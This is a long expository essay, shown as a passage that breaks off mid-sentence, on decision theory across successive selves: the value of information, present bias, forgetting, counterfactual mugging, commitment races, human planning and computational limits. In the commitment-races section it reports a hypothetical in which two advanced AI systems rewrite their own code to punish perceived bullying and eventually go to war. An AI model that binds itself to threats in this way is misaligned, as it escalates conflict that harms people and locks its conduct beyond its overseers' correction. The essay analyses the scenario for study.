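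*My take on higher-order game theory*, a forum post from 2021, presents a formal model of reasoning as choosing successors. Each agent is a rule that takes beliefs about an opponent and returns a simpler agent, possibly picked at random. That agent does the same, and the process continues until it produces a move in the game. The two players' beliefs about each other must be consistent at every stage. If several sets of beliefs are consistent, the model scores a player by the worst of them. The simplest reasoner in the model always plays the best reply to what it expects. Against a copy of itself, it reaches a Nash equilibrium, where neither player could gain by changing only its own move.

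### Why free information should not hurt

Many thoughts consist of information, and an old theorem gives a baseline for what information is worth. Ramsey (1990), in *Weight or the Value of Knowledge*, proved that when knowledge is free, it pays in expectation to acquire it. His note appeared sixty years after his death, and most writers credit the theorem to the statistician I. J. Good, who published a proof in 1967. Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, presents it as a choice between performing one of several acts now and learning the answer to some question before performing one of them. According to Good, learning the answer is always at least as good. The argument is short:

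1. Let *A* be the act that the agent would choose without learning anything.
2. Whatever the answer turns out to be, the agent can still do *A*. So the best act given that answer is at least as good as *A* is, given the same answer.
3. Average over the possible answers, weighting each by its probability. The average value of *A* is simply the value it had before the agent learned anything.
4. So an agent that learns first expects at least as much as one that does *A* straight away.

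Suppose the chance of rain is 40%, and a walker loses 1 unit of utility by carrying an umbrella and 5 by getting wet. Without a forecast, the walker should carry the umbrella and lose 1. With a perfect forecast, the walker carries it only on wet days and loses 0.4 on average. A forecast that could never change the walker's decision would leave the average loss at 1.

The theorem applies to memories as well as to new information. *Cheap Retrieval and Observation Credit Assignment from One Quantity* (2026) treats it as a simple case of a theorem by David Blackwell, and considers an agent that decides which past observations to consult before it acts. Consulting more of them never lowers the value the agent expects from its best act. *Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets* (2026) restates the theorem as the claim that a Bayesian agent trusts a more informed version of itself.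 In this form it resembles the tiling results, except that the later self only has more facts and need not reason any better.

Step 2 assumes that the agent can ignore what it learns. *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* (2026) examines this assumption for a cautious agent, which uses a set of probabilities and judges each policy by its lowest expected value across the set. If the agent can ignore a signal, receiving it cannot reduce the value the agent can guarantee itself. If the agent has to act on the signal, free information can harm it. Thoughts are often hard to ignore. A walker can ignore a forecast, but someone who has just pictured a plane crash may be unable to board calmly, even if she knows the image tells her nothing about the risk.

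*Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) lists other, less visible assumptions: dynamic consistency, the independence of the state of the world from the agent's acts, and some technical conditions on probabilities. The philosopher Brian Skyrms identified the role of dynamic consistency in 1990. The economist Jack Hirshleifer showed in 1971 that acquiring information can leave people worse off because of how others respond.

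Schwarz calls Good's conclusion "clearly false" as a general claim. Wheeler describes a common defence, that every apparent exception involves a hidden cost of learning. This defence partly depends on what we choose to count as a cost. If a later self will misuse a fact, we can count the damage as a cost of learning it, but the agent still has a reason to turn down information that it could have had for free.

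### A truth the next self would misuse

Juan Carrillo and Thomas Mariotti showed in 2000 that a person with present bias can have such a reason. Suppose an indulgence tomorrow gives a pleasure of 1 and later causes a harm of either 1.5 or 3, with equal probability. The person can find out today which it will be. With β at 1/2, tomorrow's self counts the harm at half its size.

| What tomorrow's self knows | Pleasure | Half the expected harm | What it does | What today's self wants |
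| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 1 | 1.125 | abstains | to abstain |
| The harm is 1.5 | 1 | 0.75 | indulges | to abstain |
| The harm is 3 | 1 | 1.5 | abstains | to abstain |

The pleasure and the harm both lie in the future, so today's self gives them equal weight and wants to abstain in either case. Staying ignorant ensures abstention. Finding out leads to indulgence half the time, with a net loss of 0.5 that today's self counts as 0.25. Finding out therefore lowers its expected payoff by 0.125, and it would accept a loss of up to that much to stay ignorant.

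This does not make ignorance a good general policy. If the possible harms are instead 0.5 and 4, the average is still 2.25, so an uninformed self still abstains. An informed self indulges when the harm is only 0.5, but now today's self approves, because the pleasure outweighs the harm even when both are weighted equally. Finding out therefore makes today's self better off by 0.125, whereas before it made today's self worse off by the same amount. The two selves disagree only when the expected harm is between 1 and 2. Information makes today's self worse off when it lowers tomorrow's estimate from above 2 into that range, for example when a smoker who feared the worst learns that the danger is real but smaller.

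Unlike locking the cigarettes away, refusing to learn the harm today achieves nothing if tomorrow's self can quickly look it up. In the original example, tomorrow's self would want to look. Half the time it would discover that the harm is 1.5 and enjoy an indulgence worth 1 − 0.75 = 0.25 by its own reckoning, so looking is worth 0.125 to it. Only a sophisticated agent would refuse in the first place, because a naive one expects tomorrow's self to abstain whatever it knows and so sees no reason not to look.

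One might object that tomorrow's choice will be free, so someone who can simply abstain but plans around the prediction that she won't seems to be evading responsibility for her own conduct. White (2020), in *Self-Prediction In Practical Reasoning*, grants that this objection contains some truth, but answers that imperfect agents have a responsibility to manage themselves, which seems to require taking account of the ways they are liable to go wrong.

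### Forgetting bad news

Bénabou and Tirole extended the idea to memory in 2002. A person who has already learned an inconvenient truth may be able to keep a later self from remembering it by not dwelling on it or by avoiding reminders.

Suppose a project takes 1 unit of effort and later brings a benefit of 3 units to a person with talent and 1.5 to a person without. Ahead of time, the person wants to go ahead in either case. When the time comes, present bias halves the benefit. A self that believes it has talent compares 1.5 with 1 and makes the effort, while one that believes it has none compares 0.75 with 1 and gives up. An untalented person who fails an early test would therefore like the next self to forget the result.

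But the next self may know that it tends to forget failures, so if it remembers none, it has to allow for the chance that it failed and forgot. It will go ahead only if half of 3*r* + 1.5(1 − *r*) is at least 1, where *r* is the probability it assigns to having talent. This requires *r* to be at least one third.

If half of all people have talent, and those without it forget every failure, a clean memory leaves *r* at one half, so forgetting works. If only a fifth have talent, *r* drops to one fifth and everyone with a clean memory gives up, including the talented, who never failed and would have gone ahead if forgetting hadn't made a clean memory useless as evidence of talent. In that case, a clean memory can still lead people to go ahead only if they forget no more than half of their failures, which keeps *r* at or above 0.2/(0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5), or one third.

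*On Defecting On Yourself* describes a cruder trick that the author's brother uses when he is tired on a run. He swears that he will stop at the next lamppost, and when he gets there he picks another. This keeps him going only as long as each new self believes a promise that all the earlier ones broke. A runner who reasoned as Bénabou and Tirole assume would stop believing it after a few lampposts. The author's first reaction was that a person needs to be able to trust his past self.

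In a 2020 study by the economist Florian Zimmermann, participants took an intelligence test and received partial feedback about how they ranked in a small group. Both good and bad feedback immediately changed their estimates of their rank. A month later, the effect of good feedback remained, but the effect of bad feedback had largely faded. We would expect this pattern if people forget bad news to stay motivated, but also if they forget it because remembering is unpleasant.

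### The trillionth digit of pi

So far, only the agent's later selves could make a thought harmful to it. Other agents can too, if they base their actions on what the agent would think or do. The standard example is *counterfactual mugging*. A reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, it asks the agent for $100. On tails, it gives the agent $1,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid on heads.

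Once the coin has landed heads, paying brings the agent nothing. Before the toss, the agent would want to be someone who pays, because a payer gains $450 on average if the predictor is always right (half of $1,000 minus half of $100). If the predictor is right only with probability *r*, being a payer raises the chance of getting the $1,000 on tails from 1 − *r* to *r*. With these sums, that is worth the risk of losing $100 on heads whenever *r* is above 55%.

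Now suppose the trillionth digit of pi replaces the coin, with an even digit counting as heads. The digit already has a definite value, but an agent that has not calculated it gives even and odd a probability of one half each, and would commit to paying. An agent that has calculated it and found it even would refuse, since it now regards the $1,000 as impossible. This assumes that the predictor did not choose the digit for being even. An agent that expects such an offer, and knows it will act on its latest beliefs, has a reason not to calculate the digit.

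Martín Soto, who worked with Demski on updateless choice, argued in 2024 that the same trade-off arises for every piece of information. Learning the digit could help the agent in any situation that depends on it. But if the agent lets the digit affect its actions, it stops coordinating with the self it would have been if the digit had been different. If it knew when it would need the digit, such as when a quiz show host asked for it, it could commit to working it out then and forgetting it afterwards. Usually, though, it can't foresee where a fact will matter.

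Soto argues that if an agent learns everything and decides afterwards what to use, the same problem arises for that decision. If the decision depends on what the agent has learned, the information has already influenced it. If it does not, the agent is just carrying out a policy that it chose without the information.

Yudkowsky objected that this makes updateless agents sound afraid of information, when they are the agents that information cannot harm. Such an agent can calculate the digit, see that it is even, and pay the $100 anyway, as its earlier self would have wanted. He thought it would need to stay ignorant only if some perverse agent punished it for knowing, even though doing so left the punisher worse off.

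Soto agreed, and said he had exaggerated to illustrate the point. His trade-off is about whether to let later acts depend on the digit, not whether to look at it, and the agent has to decide this using its earliest beliefs, which may be poor. Agents that start from different beliefs may also decide differently, and so fail to coordinate. Yudkowsky's answer holds for an agent whose starting beliefs are sound. The dispute is over how often advanced agents would have sound beliefs before they made commitments they could not revise, and neither had a way to measure that.

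Another participant in the discussion proposed a compromise in which an agent updates on the results of its own calculations but not on what it observes. It would still pay when a coin landed heads, and it would never have a reason to avoid thinking. It would lose the $450 in the version with pi, but the participant accepted this because such offers seemed unlikely to be common. Soto mainly worried that other agents might not follow the same rule and might exploit one that did.

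### Committing before thinking

Offers that depend on digits of pi may never occur, but bargaining has a similar structure. *The Commitment Races problem* concerns agents that choose only by expected consequences and ignore how a situation came about. Such an agent will threaten anyone who seems likely to give in without retaliating, and will give in to credible threats unless its reputation is at stake. When two of these agents meet, each wants to commit first, so that the other has to take its commitment as given.

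The usual illustration is Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver who visibly throws out the steering wheel wins if the other can still swerve. The outcome depends on the order in which the agents learn about each other, which may differ from chronological order. An agent yields to whatever commitments it knows about when it chooses. Soto pointed out that an agent can learn about its opponent just by thinking about them. A driver who works out that the other has probably thrown away the wheel is in nearly the same position as one who saw it happen.

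Suppose that for each driver, winning is worth 1, yielding −1, a crash −10, and both swerving 0. One driver believes with probability *p* that the other is still waiting, and with probability 1 − *p* that the other has already committed to going straight. Throwing out the wheel now is worth *p* − 10(1 − *p*). Looking first is worth −(1 − *p*), if we assume that two drivers who both look end up swerving. Throwing out the wheel now is therefore better whenever *p* is above 0.9. If each driver is 95% sure that the other is waiting, both throw out their wheels and crash, even though each calculated correctly from what they believed.

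*The Commitment Races problem* describes a hypothetical slower commitment race between two advanced AI systems. Early on, after a little thought about game theory, each modifies itself to punish anyone who bullies it. Their formulas for a fair division differ slightly, so a demand that one considers reasonable counts as bullying to the other. When they meet many years later, they go to war.

The author argues that cleverness may not protect an agent from making a bad commitment. Agents would benefit collectively from learning more before they commit, but each gains individually by committing sooner, and so may commit before it is clever enough to foresee the problem. Even if ruinous threats are rare among people, the author gives two reasons to expect the problem to be worse for machines. A program can bind itself by changing its code, whereas people can seldom bind themselves so completely,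 and some AI systems may have less to fear from retaliation or a bad reputation. Neither reason is evidence of how often the problem would arise, and the author is unsure that it is a big one. On first hearing of updatelessness, the author resolved to be updateless from then on, and was later glad to have had no way of making the resolution binding.

To discourage such races, a participant in the discussion with Soto suggested that an agent who finds the other driver committed to going straight should sometimes go straight too, just often enough that the committed driver expects less than the 0 both would get by swerving. With the payoffs above, any chance greater than 1 in 11 is enough. At 1 in 11, the policy lowers the agent's own expected result from −1 to about −1.8, and it deters only drivers who thought about the agent before they committed. Soto asked why an agent that already knows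 about the commitment should accept the extra loss, unless it cares about fairness for its own sake. The other driver might also respond by punishing any agent whose notion of fairness is too far from its own.

Some kinds of thinking may be safer. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* finds that an agent can expect substantial benefits from refining its own values even in games of extreme conflict, where guarantees about the value of information no longer hold.

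### Can an agent choose its thoughts?

All these models let an agent weigh up a thought and then decide whether to hold it. But someone who weighs up the thought that her husband may be lying has already had it, and it may have affected her by the time she decides that it would do her no good.

Choosing whether to have a thought is easier when the agent can refer to it without having it. A person can decide to leave an envelope of test results sealed, or not to calculate the trillionth digit of pi, without knowing what she would find. Carrillo and Mariotti's agent only needs to make this kind of choice. Bénabou and Tirole's agent has a harder task because she has already received the bad news and can affect only how easily she recalls it.

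In 1987, the psychologist Daniel Wegner and three colleagues tested whether people can keep a thought away by trying. They asked students to spend five minutes saying whatever came into their heads while trying not to think of a white bear, and to ring a bell if the bear came up. It came up more than once a minute on average. The students then spent five minutes trying to think of the bear, and thought of it more often than a comparison group that had tried to think of it from the beginning. Wegner later explained that suppressing a thought involves watching for it, which makes it more likely to come to mind.

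Later work supports the rebound but suggests it is modest. Jonathan Abramowitz and colleagues combined 28 controlled studies in 2001 and found a small to moderate effect. In 2020, Deming Wang and colleagues analyzed 31 studies and found a rebound whether or not people had another task to occupy them. While people were still suppressing the thought, it became more frequent than usual only if they had such a task.

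Some experiments suggest that trying not to hold a thought can leave the next self with less of it. If suppression always caused a rebound, it would usually be a bad move, because the next self would get more of what the present one wanted to keep from it. In 2001, Michael Anderson and Collin Green had people learn pairs of words, then showed them one word of a pair and asked them to keep the other out of mind. After many repetitions, people recalled the suppressed words less well than words they had neither practised nor suppressed. Zulkayda Mamat and Anderson tried a similar method in 2023 with 120 people in 16 countries. Over three days of online training, some of them practised blocking out events they feared when reminded of them. They came to find those events less vivid and less frightening, and rebounds were rare.

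A difference between the tasks may explain the results. Wegner's students had to watch for the bear the whole time. Anderson's participants stopped a memory as it began to come back after a reminder, so they did not have to watch for it between reminders. An agent that wants to spare its successor a thought may therefore do better to practise its response to particular reminders than to forbid the subject.

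It can also replace the thought with another. In a second experiment, Wegner's group told some students to think of a red Volkswagen whenever the bear came to mind, and this reduced the rebound. *Self-Management*, a book chapter on how people adjust their own beliefs, tastes and ways of framing a choice, gives a gentler example. A traveller who used to think of journeys where flying is much faster than the train starts to think of journeys where the train is much faster. This changes which facts come to mind when she books a ticket, without requiring her to believe anything new.

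Soto gave the same answer when someone suggested that a machine could avoid the problem by working through a dangerous thought in a sealed-off part of its memory and deleting everything except the results that were safe to keep. He said that whatever decides which results are safe must either depend on what the thought contained or follow a rule that the machine chose without knowing what the thought contained.

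## How human planning compares with the models

Someone who decides in March to spend August in Portugal usually doesn't know yet which hotel she will book, or what she will do if it rains. The selves in the models so far either follow a complete plan or decide afresh at each step. People mostly do something in between. They settle one question, don't reconsider it unless something prompts them to, and leave the rest open.

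### Settling one question at a time

The philosopher Michael Bratman developed the best-known account of this kind of planning. In *A Planning Agent's Self-Governance Over Time* (2017), he gives the example of someone who expects to be short of time at an evening interview. Earlier in the day, she decides on a strategy for answering certain questions and works out some of the details, then fills in the rest during the interview. Her intention settles what to do, so she can stop weighing alternatives. It leaves her with smaller problems to solve, such as which examples to use, and rules out solutions that don't fit the strategy.

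Bratman's plans are partial, whereas the plans in earlier sections specify what to do at every later decision point the agent might reach. A strategy in game theory is even more complete, because it also specifies an act at points the strategy itself rules out. For example, if an agent faces ten choices in a row with two options each, the tree has 1,023 decision points. A strategy specifies an act at all of them, though the agent will reach only ten.

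Roy (2005), in *What does Game Theory have to do with Plans?*, argues that this difference doesn't matter for an ideal agent, which can compute and store a full strategy effortlessly. It matters for people because a partial plan limits which options they consider. A game theorist starts with a game tree already drawn, but for a person with limited time, drawing the tree can be as hard as finding the best route through it.

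Intentions also have to be stable. Bratman's *Planning and the Stability of Intention* argues that it is rational to resist reconsidering prior intentions, and that people often keep them out of habit, without deciding to. Bratman largely judges such habits by their overall consequences rather than by the result in each case. He restricts this principle to avoid recommending that people follow a good rule where it plainly does harm.

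Stable plans matter even when nothing tempts the agent. Jean-Paul Sartre described a young man who had to choose between staying with his mother and joining the Free French. Suppose he decides to stay, then changes his mind without learning anything new. Each choice follows from something he values, and he can't rank the two values. Bratman thinks the young man governs himself at each moment but governs his life over time less than if he had kept to his first choice. Assigning both options the same number would misdescribe the case, because a small extra benefit would break a tie between equal options but might leave the young man just as undecided.

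### Acting together with oneself

Bratman compares carrying out a plan over time to acting with other people, though he does not think a person is literally several agents. When two people paint a house together, each intends that they paint it, partly through the other's intention, and each fits the details of their work to the other's. Similarly, the interviewee intends in the morning to act through the intention she will have that evening, and in the evening she fits her answers to what she worked out earlier. Her earlier self can influence her later self but not the reverse, so her case is more like several generations building a cathedral.

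He rejects McClennen's explanation of resolute choice as a bargain between selves, because the earlier self will be gone before it can respond to the later one keeping or breaking the bargain. This objection has less force against Ainslie's account, which doesn't need a past self to enforce anything. In that account, today's self resists temptation because a lapse would change what later selves expect of one another.

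Willpower is a harder case for Bratman. Someone resolves in the morning to have only one drink at a party, knowing that at the party she will think it better to have more. She must then either act against her judgment at the time or lose the continuity that self-government over time requires. Bratman answers that she may also care about governing her own life over time, and that if she cares enough, she will favour keeping the resolution at the party too.

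A model of successive selves can represent this concern as an extra value. At six o'clock, the woman with the alarm clock assigns a value of 9 to sleeping on and 5 to getting up. If following through on her plan is worth more than 4 to her, she gets up. Bratman allows that other concerns may outweigh this one, so his account explains how willpower is possible without implying that a rational person must have it.

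### Guidance without force

Ferrero (2010), in *Decisions, Diachronic Autonomy & the Division of Deliberative Labor*, asks how a past decision can affect a later self without manipulating it. A commitment device changes the later self's situation, whereas an ordinary decision leaves it unchanged and saves the later self from having to deliberate again.

In Ferrero's view, the later self treats the decision as an *exclusionary reason*, a term from the philosopher Joseph Raz for a reason to leave certain other reasons out of account. The decision to get up does not outweigh the warmth of the bed. It removes the warmth from the things the woman has to consider. She can properly rely on it under four conditions:

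- Her earlier self was thinking competently.
- She is in no better position to think about the matter now.
- Her earlier self judged by the values she holds now.
- She can reasonably expect that she would reach the same conclusion if she thought as clearly as she did then.

If she is merely foggy at six, her decision still has authority, because a clear-headed version of her would agree with it. If she has truly come to value sleep more, the third condition fails and she may set the decision aside. A resolute agent would get up in both cases. But a foggy person may be unable to tell which case she is in.

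Ferrero also points out that agents who could always deliberate perfectly would not need decisions about the future. They could carry out long projects by relying on themselves to reach the same conclusion each time. On this account, past decisions have authority because of human limits.

### Can values do all the work?

In 2025 the philosopher and psychiatrist Chandra Sripada set out a rival view, the "valuationist" model. As *Beyond Deliberation*, an abstract for a 2026 philosophy and psychology conference, describes it, people act on values that they consult at each decision, and intentions explain little. On this view, people keep to a long project because the values that favour it stay much the same.

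Another abstract for the conference, *Plans, Planning, and Intention* (2026), challenges Bratman using *reinforcement learning*, in which an agent learns the value of acts from the gap between the results it expected and those it got. The evidence is that, in tasks where a first choice affects which options a person is likely to face next, people's first choices reflect both the likelihood and the value of the later options. The abstract concludes that planning is simulating future outcomes, and that people choose ends and means together instead of fixing an end and then looking for means.

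This shows that people can look ahead before they choose, but it is weaker evidence about what happens afterwards. Someone could choose Portugal and how to get there in a single mental simulation, then not reconsider either until August.

*Memory, Reinforcement Learning, and Temporally Extended Agency*, from the same conference, defends longer-lasting intentions with the example of an unpleasant task due by Friday. A person can put the task off each day, but the risk grows that something will stop her from doing it at all. People can plan to do such a task early in the week and then do it. According to the abstract, current learning models can't explain this satisfactorily, because memory in those models only supplies information about facts and values, while resisting temptation also requires memory to preserve a commitment.

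Comparing values may explain more than this. Suppose doing the task has a disutility of 4 on any day, missing the deadline has a disutility of 20, and present bias halves the weight of everything later. If a person waits a day, she expects to miss the deadline with probability *q* and otherwise to do the task tomorrow. The weighted disutility of waiting is then half of 4(1 − *q*) + 20*q*, or 2 + 8*q*. She does the task today only if *q* is above one quarter, which is unlikely on a quiet Monday. But a sophisticated Monday self may foresee that later selves would keep putting the task off. She would then consider the risk over the whole delay, which could easily exceed one quarter. If it does, she does the task on Monday without needing an intention that resists reconsideration.

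Valuationism also needs a scale on which people can compare very different things. Walasek and Brown (2023), in *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice*, argue that no universal scale exists, and that people compare options only in relation to a more specific value, which may reflect their current goal or state. Sripada (2026), in *The case for value as a common currency in decision-making*, replies to such critics partly by distinguishing a currency used in making decisions from one used in learning. This dispute also matters for the models in earlier sections, which all put numbers on outcomes as different as sleep and punctuality.

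*Beyond Deliberation* proposes a compromise in which intentions filter a person's options before she compares their values. Someone committed to one career may never consider a job in another, even though she would value it highly if she did. A filter based only on value would let that job through.

### Keeping a goal after a setback

Psychologists including Shaozhe Cheng and Tao Gao have tested whether people keep to an intention when they would do better to drop it. Participants moved a marker across a 15-by-15 grid to either of two equally distant destinations. They had to use as few steps as possible, and the instructions did not mention commitment. At every step, the marker had a 10% chance of drifting into a neighbouring cell.

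After nine rounds like this, the program disrupted the tenth. As soon as a participant moved towards one destination and away from the other, the program pushed the marker one cell the opposite way, which left the chosen destination two steps farther away than the other. A simulated agent that only maximised expected reward always switched to the nearer one.

| Setting | Participants | Kept the first goal |
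| --- | --- | --- |
| Alone, 2022 paper | 50 | 70% |
| Alone, with a 2-second pause after each disruption | 20 | 30% |
| Alone, with a 5-second pause after each disruption | 20 | 30% |
| Alone, 2025 paper | 50 | 56% |
| Another person sitting in the room | 50 | 86% |
| Beside a computer player they believed was human | 50 | 88% |
| Beside a human player | 50 | 92% |

The participants in the 2025 solo experiment could find the shorter route. In the nine rounds with random disruptions, they ended up at the wrong destination only 1.8% of the time.

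*Intentional Commitment as Goal Perseverance in Human Planning* (Cheng, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) used pauses to test whether people keep their goals to save thinking. If they do, they should keep them less often when they have time to plan again. Participants did keep their goals less often when given a pause, but the result is preliminary because only six people in each group of 20 kept the goal and data collection was still under way. The screen was also blank during the pause except for a request to wait, so participants could not study the grid, and the break itself may have weakened their commitment to the goal. The longer pause had no more effect than the shorter one.

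*Spontaneous coordination with self-commitment* (Cheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) found that people persisted more in company, even when the other person just sat behind them reading a book. The increase was 30 percentage points compared with the 2025 solo group, but 16 compared with the 2022 solo group, where it narrowly missed statistical significance. The 2022 paper also reports rates of 86% and 88% for similar social settings, so the two papers may share some data. In the two solo groups combined, 63% kept their goal, still well below the 86% in company.

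When there was a computer player, participants also tended to avoid its destination, choosing a different one in 70% of rounds, although they knew that both players could use the same one. They took longer to reveal where they were heading, which did not happen when someone was merely in the room. Cheng and colleagues suggest that commitment began as a way of being predictable to others, and that people later used it to coordinate with their own future selves. They note that children can form joint commitments as young as three, but learn to keep to their own goal over several steps at around six. The results fit this explanation, but another possibility is that people simply dislike looking indecisive.

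These experiments count against the idea that people only compare the remaining distances. They don't refute valuationism, because a person might value finishing what she started, or want to avoid the effort of planning a new route. Keeping the original goal also took only two extra steps. People might give up a goal more readily if keeping it cost them a day's pay.

### How far ahead people look

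The grid was small enough to see at a glance, but most problems are too large for that. With *K* options at each of *N* decisions, there are *K*<sup>*N*</sup> possible sequences. *Looking deeper into the algorithms underlying human planning*, a February 2026 review by Kuperwajs, Russek and colleagues, describes how people plan without examining every sequence.

The evidence suggests that how far ahead people plan varies with the task and their skill, and the review gives no single figure. In one experiment, people traced a path through disks scrolling down a touchscreen, and larger disks earned more. They planned several steps ahead. To save effort, they preferred to look less far ahead or update their plans less often rather than calculate less precisely.

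People also simplify the tree. They drop unpromising branches, which can make them miss a route that begins with a loss and leads to a larger gain. They divide a problem into subtasks and may represent only the details they need. In one model, a person simulates a few steps and then relies on habit to judge the steps after that.

Kuperwajs and colleagues describe a more detailed model of people playing a version of noughts and crosses in which players try to get four in a row on a board of 4 by 9 squares. The game has about 12 million billion unfinished positions. The model scores a position by the patterns on the board, explores the most promising line of play, and uses what it finds to revise the scores of earlier moves. It also overlooks some patterns at random, as people do. When the researchers fitted it to real players, experts searched deeper than novices and overlooked fewer patterns.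 The evidence on whether chess experts search deeper is mixed.

This kind of search resembles backward induction, since the value of a move depends on what would follow it. But it covers only part of the tree, and the person has to guess the value of the positions where it stops. How far ahead a person looks can therefore matter as much as whether she is naive or sophisticated.

The film-goer in the four-week task shows why. To write the report, she must miss a film worth 3, 5, 8 or 13 to her, depending on the week, and she gives later losses half weight. Suppose she correctly predicts her later selves' choices for the weeks she looks ahead, but treats the last of those weeks as the deadline.

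| Weeks she looks ahead | When she writes the report | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One | week 4 | 13 |
| Two | week 1 | 3 |
| Three | week 2 | 5 |

When she looks one week ahead, the next week's cost always seems smaller than the current week's, so she keeps waiting. When she looks two weeks ahead, she foresees that next week's self would wait until week 3. Half of week 3's cost of 8 is more than this week's cost of 3, so she writes the report at once. When she looks three weeks ahead, she sees the whole problem and waits a week, as the sophisticated agent did. Her predictions are then more accurate than when she looks two weeks ahead, but her cost is 2 higher.

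### Are later selves other people?

Most models of successive selves treat them as separate agents for convenience. Jamison and Wegener propose in *Multiple Selves in Intertemporal Choice* that people actually regard their future selves as separate persons, and that this shows in their brain systems and decisions. Choosing between now and later would then literally be a strategic interaction between selves. They cite evidence that imagining oneself in the future involves brain systems similar to those for thinking about other minds. They suggest that choices between earlier and later rewards offer a closer comparison, because they involve predicting one's own future actions.

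They think brain imaging studies appear to confirm this link, and they propose further experiments to find out what it consists of. But shared brain systems would not show that people treat their future selves like other people. A person may have to step outside her present point of view to consider tomorrow's needs, yet still think of those needs as her own. In 2026, Kuperwajs and colleagues still listed how planning interacts with social cognition (thinking about other people) among the field's open questions.

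The claim also fits naive planners badly. A player who expects a rival to have different aims tries to allow for those aims, but a naive person assumes that her later selves will want what she wants now. Bartels and Rips found that people who feel more connected to their future selves are more willing to wait, so how separate a later self seems is probably a matter of degree.

The evidence therefore supports some overlap between thinking about one's future self and thinking about others, but not the claim that people treat the two alike. A model with separate players can still be useful, because it doesn't depend on that claim.

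### Adding intentions to a chain of selves

A model of successive selves can include intentions in the mental state that each self passes to the next. To behave like the people in the grid experiments, the next self would also need a different decision rule. It would choose among the options that the inherited intention leaves open, and reconsider the others only when something prompted it to. The modeller would have to specify what counts as a prompt, and how the person came to see those options and not others.

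Even this version leaves out what happens between decisions. *Beyond Deliberation* describes someone who chose a career months ago and hasn't thought about the choice since, but finds that it no longer appeals to her. The abstract suggests that memory can alter an intention while she is doing other things. Replaying past experiences may change how much she values the career. The details of her intention may also fade, so that a commitment to one job becomes a commitment to a kind of work, and a similar job elsewhere that she would once have ruled out becomes acceptable. In the usual model, a plan changes only when some self makes a choice, but no self chose this change, and she may discover it only when she next has to act.

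## The objection from computational limits

People look only a limited distance ahead, and no real agent could exactly follow some of the models in earlier sections. A self with limited time cannot list all the plans open to it or fully simulate a successor as complex as itself. It also seems unable to decide what to think about without already thinking. If the theory of successor agents requires a self to do any of these things, it does not describe any real agent.

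### How fast plans multiply

Suppose an agent chooses between two acts at each step and then observes one of two things. A three-step plan must specify an act for the first step, one for each of the two possible first observations, and one for each of the four possible pairs of observations. That makes seven decisions with two options each, so there are 2<sup>7</sup> = 128 plans. Four steps give 32,768 plans, and ten steps give about 10<sup>308</sup>.

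Backward induction visits each decision point once rather than listing plans. This includes the points that follow acts the agent will reject. A three-step problem has 1 + 4 + 16 = 21 points. A ten-step problem has 349,525, which a computer can handle easily, but a thirty-step problem has nearly 4 × 10<sup>17</sup>. Dividing a problem among successive selves therefore saves a lot of work, but long problems remain unmanageable, and agents that forget can face even harder ones.

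In *Against Optimality*, the philosopher John Pollock considers an agent that notices only 300 yes-or-no features of its surroundings. He calculates that it can distinguish about 10<sup>90</sup> situations, more than the estimated number of elementary particles in the universe. A plan for the agent's whole life would have to specify an act for each situation.

But a problem with a vast number of possible states can still be easy. In another of Pollock's examples, a table holds 300 blocks, each with its own button. Pressing a button costs $2 and makes a robot arm try to remove the block. The agent earns $100 if the arm succeeds. Each block has an even chance of being greasy, and the arm removes a greasy block only one time in ten. The agent has 300 chances to press a button, and between presses it can pay $1 to see which blocks remain. None of the planning programs Pollock surveyed at the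 time could solve it, but everyone he asked quickly saw the answer, which is to press each button once and never pay to look.

The first press of any button is worth 0.55 × $100 − $2 = $53. If a block is still there after one press, it must be greasy, so pressing its button again is worth only $8. There are enough new buttons to use up every press, so the agent should press a new one each time, whatever it sees on the table.

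### A successor too complex to simulate

Simulating all of a successor's thinking generally takes at least as much computation as the thinking itself. If the successor would simulate its own successor, the first agent has to simulate that simulation too.

*Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) proves that even an agent with unlimited time could not choose from all possible successors. Suppose an agent can perform two acts in the world and has a list of *N* policies to give its successor. Each move combines an act with a policy from the list, so there are 2*N* possible first moves. Policies that start with different moves are different policies, so there must be at least 2*N* of them, which is more than the list contains. Lengthening the list doesn't help, and the proof also covers infinite lists.

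However, an agent can often predict its successor well enough without simulating it. The woman with the alarm clock needs only a rough estimate of *p*, her chance of getting up, and she can base it on how she behaved on other cold mornings. In other cases an agent can rely on general facts about its successor, as in Vingean reflection, or on an identity its selves share.

### Deciding how to decide

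In 1967 the statistician Leonard Savage described a person who has to bet on a remote digit of pi. Expected utility theory requires her to act on everything that follows from what she knows, so she would have to calculate the digit even if the prize weren't worth the effort. Savage asked whether the theory could take the effort of thinking into account without leading to paradox.

However, limiting deliberation requires a further decision. In *Two paradoxes of bounded rationality*, Thorstad (2022) gives the example of someone choosing how much to save for retirement. She first has to choose how to make that decision, but she could also deliberate about how to choose that method, and so on without end. In daily life people stop somewhere. Lin argues in *On the regress problem of deciding how to decide* that the problem is to explain what would make stopping rational.

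Lipman (1991), in *How to Decide How to Decide How to*, imagines offering someone a choice between $100 and a bet that pays nothing if a particular 500-digit number is prime and $200 otherwise. The number determines which option is better, but she may not know which it is. Lipman therefore treats both "prime" and "not prime" as possible for her, even though one contradicts the rules of arithmetic. Thinking is then a way of ruling out impossible answers.

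She now has a third option, to test whether the number is prime. If she is unsure how to do that, she has a fourth, to buy a book of algorithms. Lipman proved that if we keep adding her uncertainties and her ways of resolving them, we eventually reach a complete set of options, with nothing left to add. This may take more than an ordinary infinite sequence of stages. Only the modeller has to go through these stages, since the agent just takes whatever option looks best to her.

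Thorstad doubts that such an elaborate problem has much to do with the ones people face. He proposes judging each level of thinking separately. Suppose a traveller decides to book the first hotel room she finds that costs under $150, is within five miles of a conference, and has three stars and breakfast. She may pass up an excellent $100 room six miles away and book a mediocre one. Thorstad would say that her rule was a rational way to search, since comparing every room would take too long, but that her choice of room was irrational.

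On this view, people face only the first few levels of the regress, because they can't control their thinking beyond those levels. If someone could deliberate at the twelfth level, doing nothing might be the rational choice there. This explains how the regress can end, but the traveller still needs a way to tell whether another minute of searching is worthwhile.

### What a thought is worth

The computer scientists Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald developed a general answer for machines. *Metareasoning* means deciding which computations to run, given that they take time or effort. Considering one computation *c* at a time, its value is:

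```
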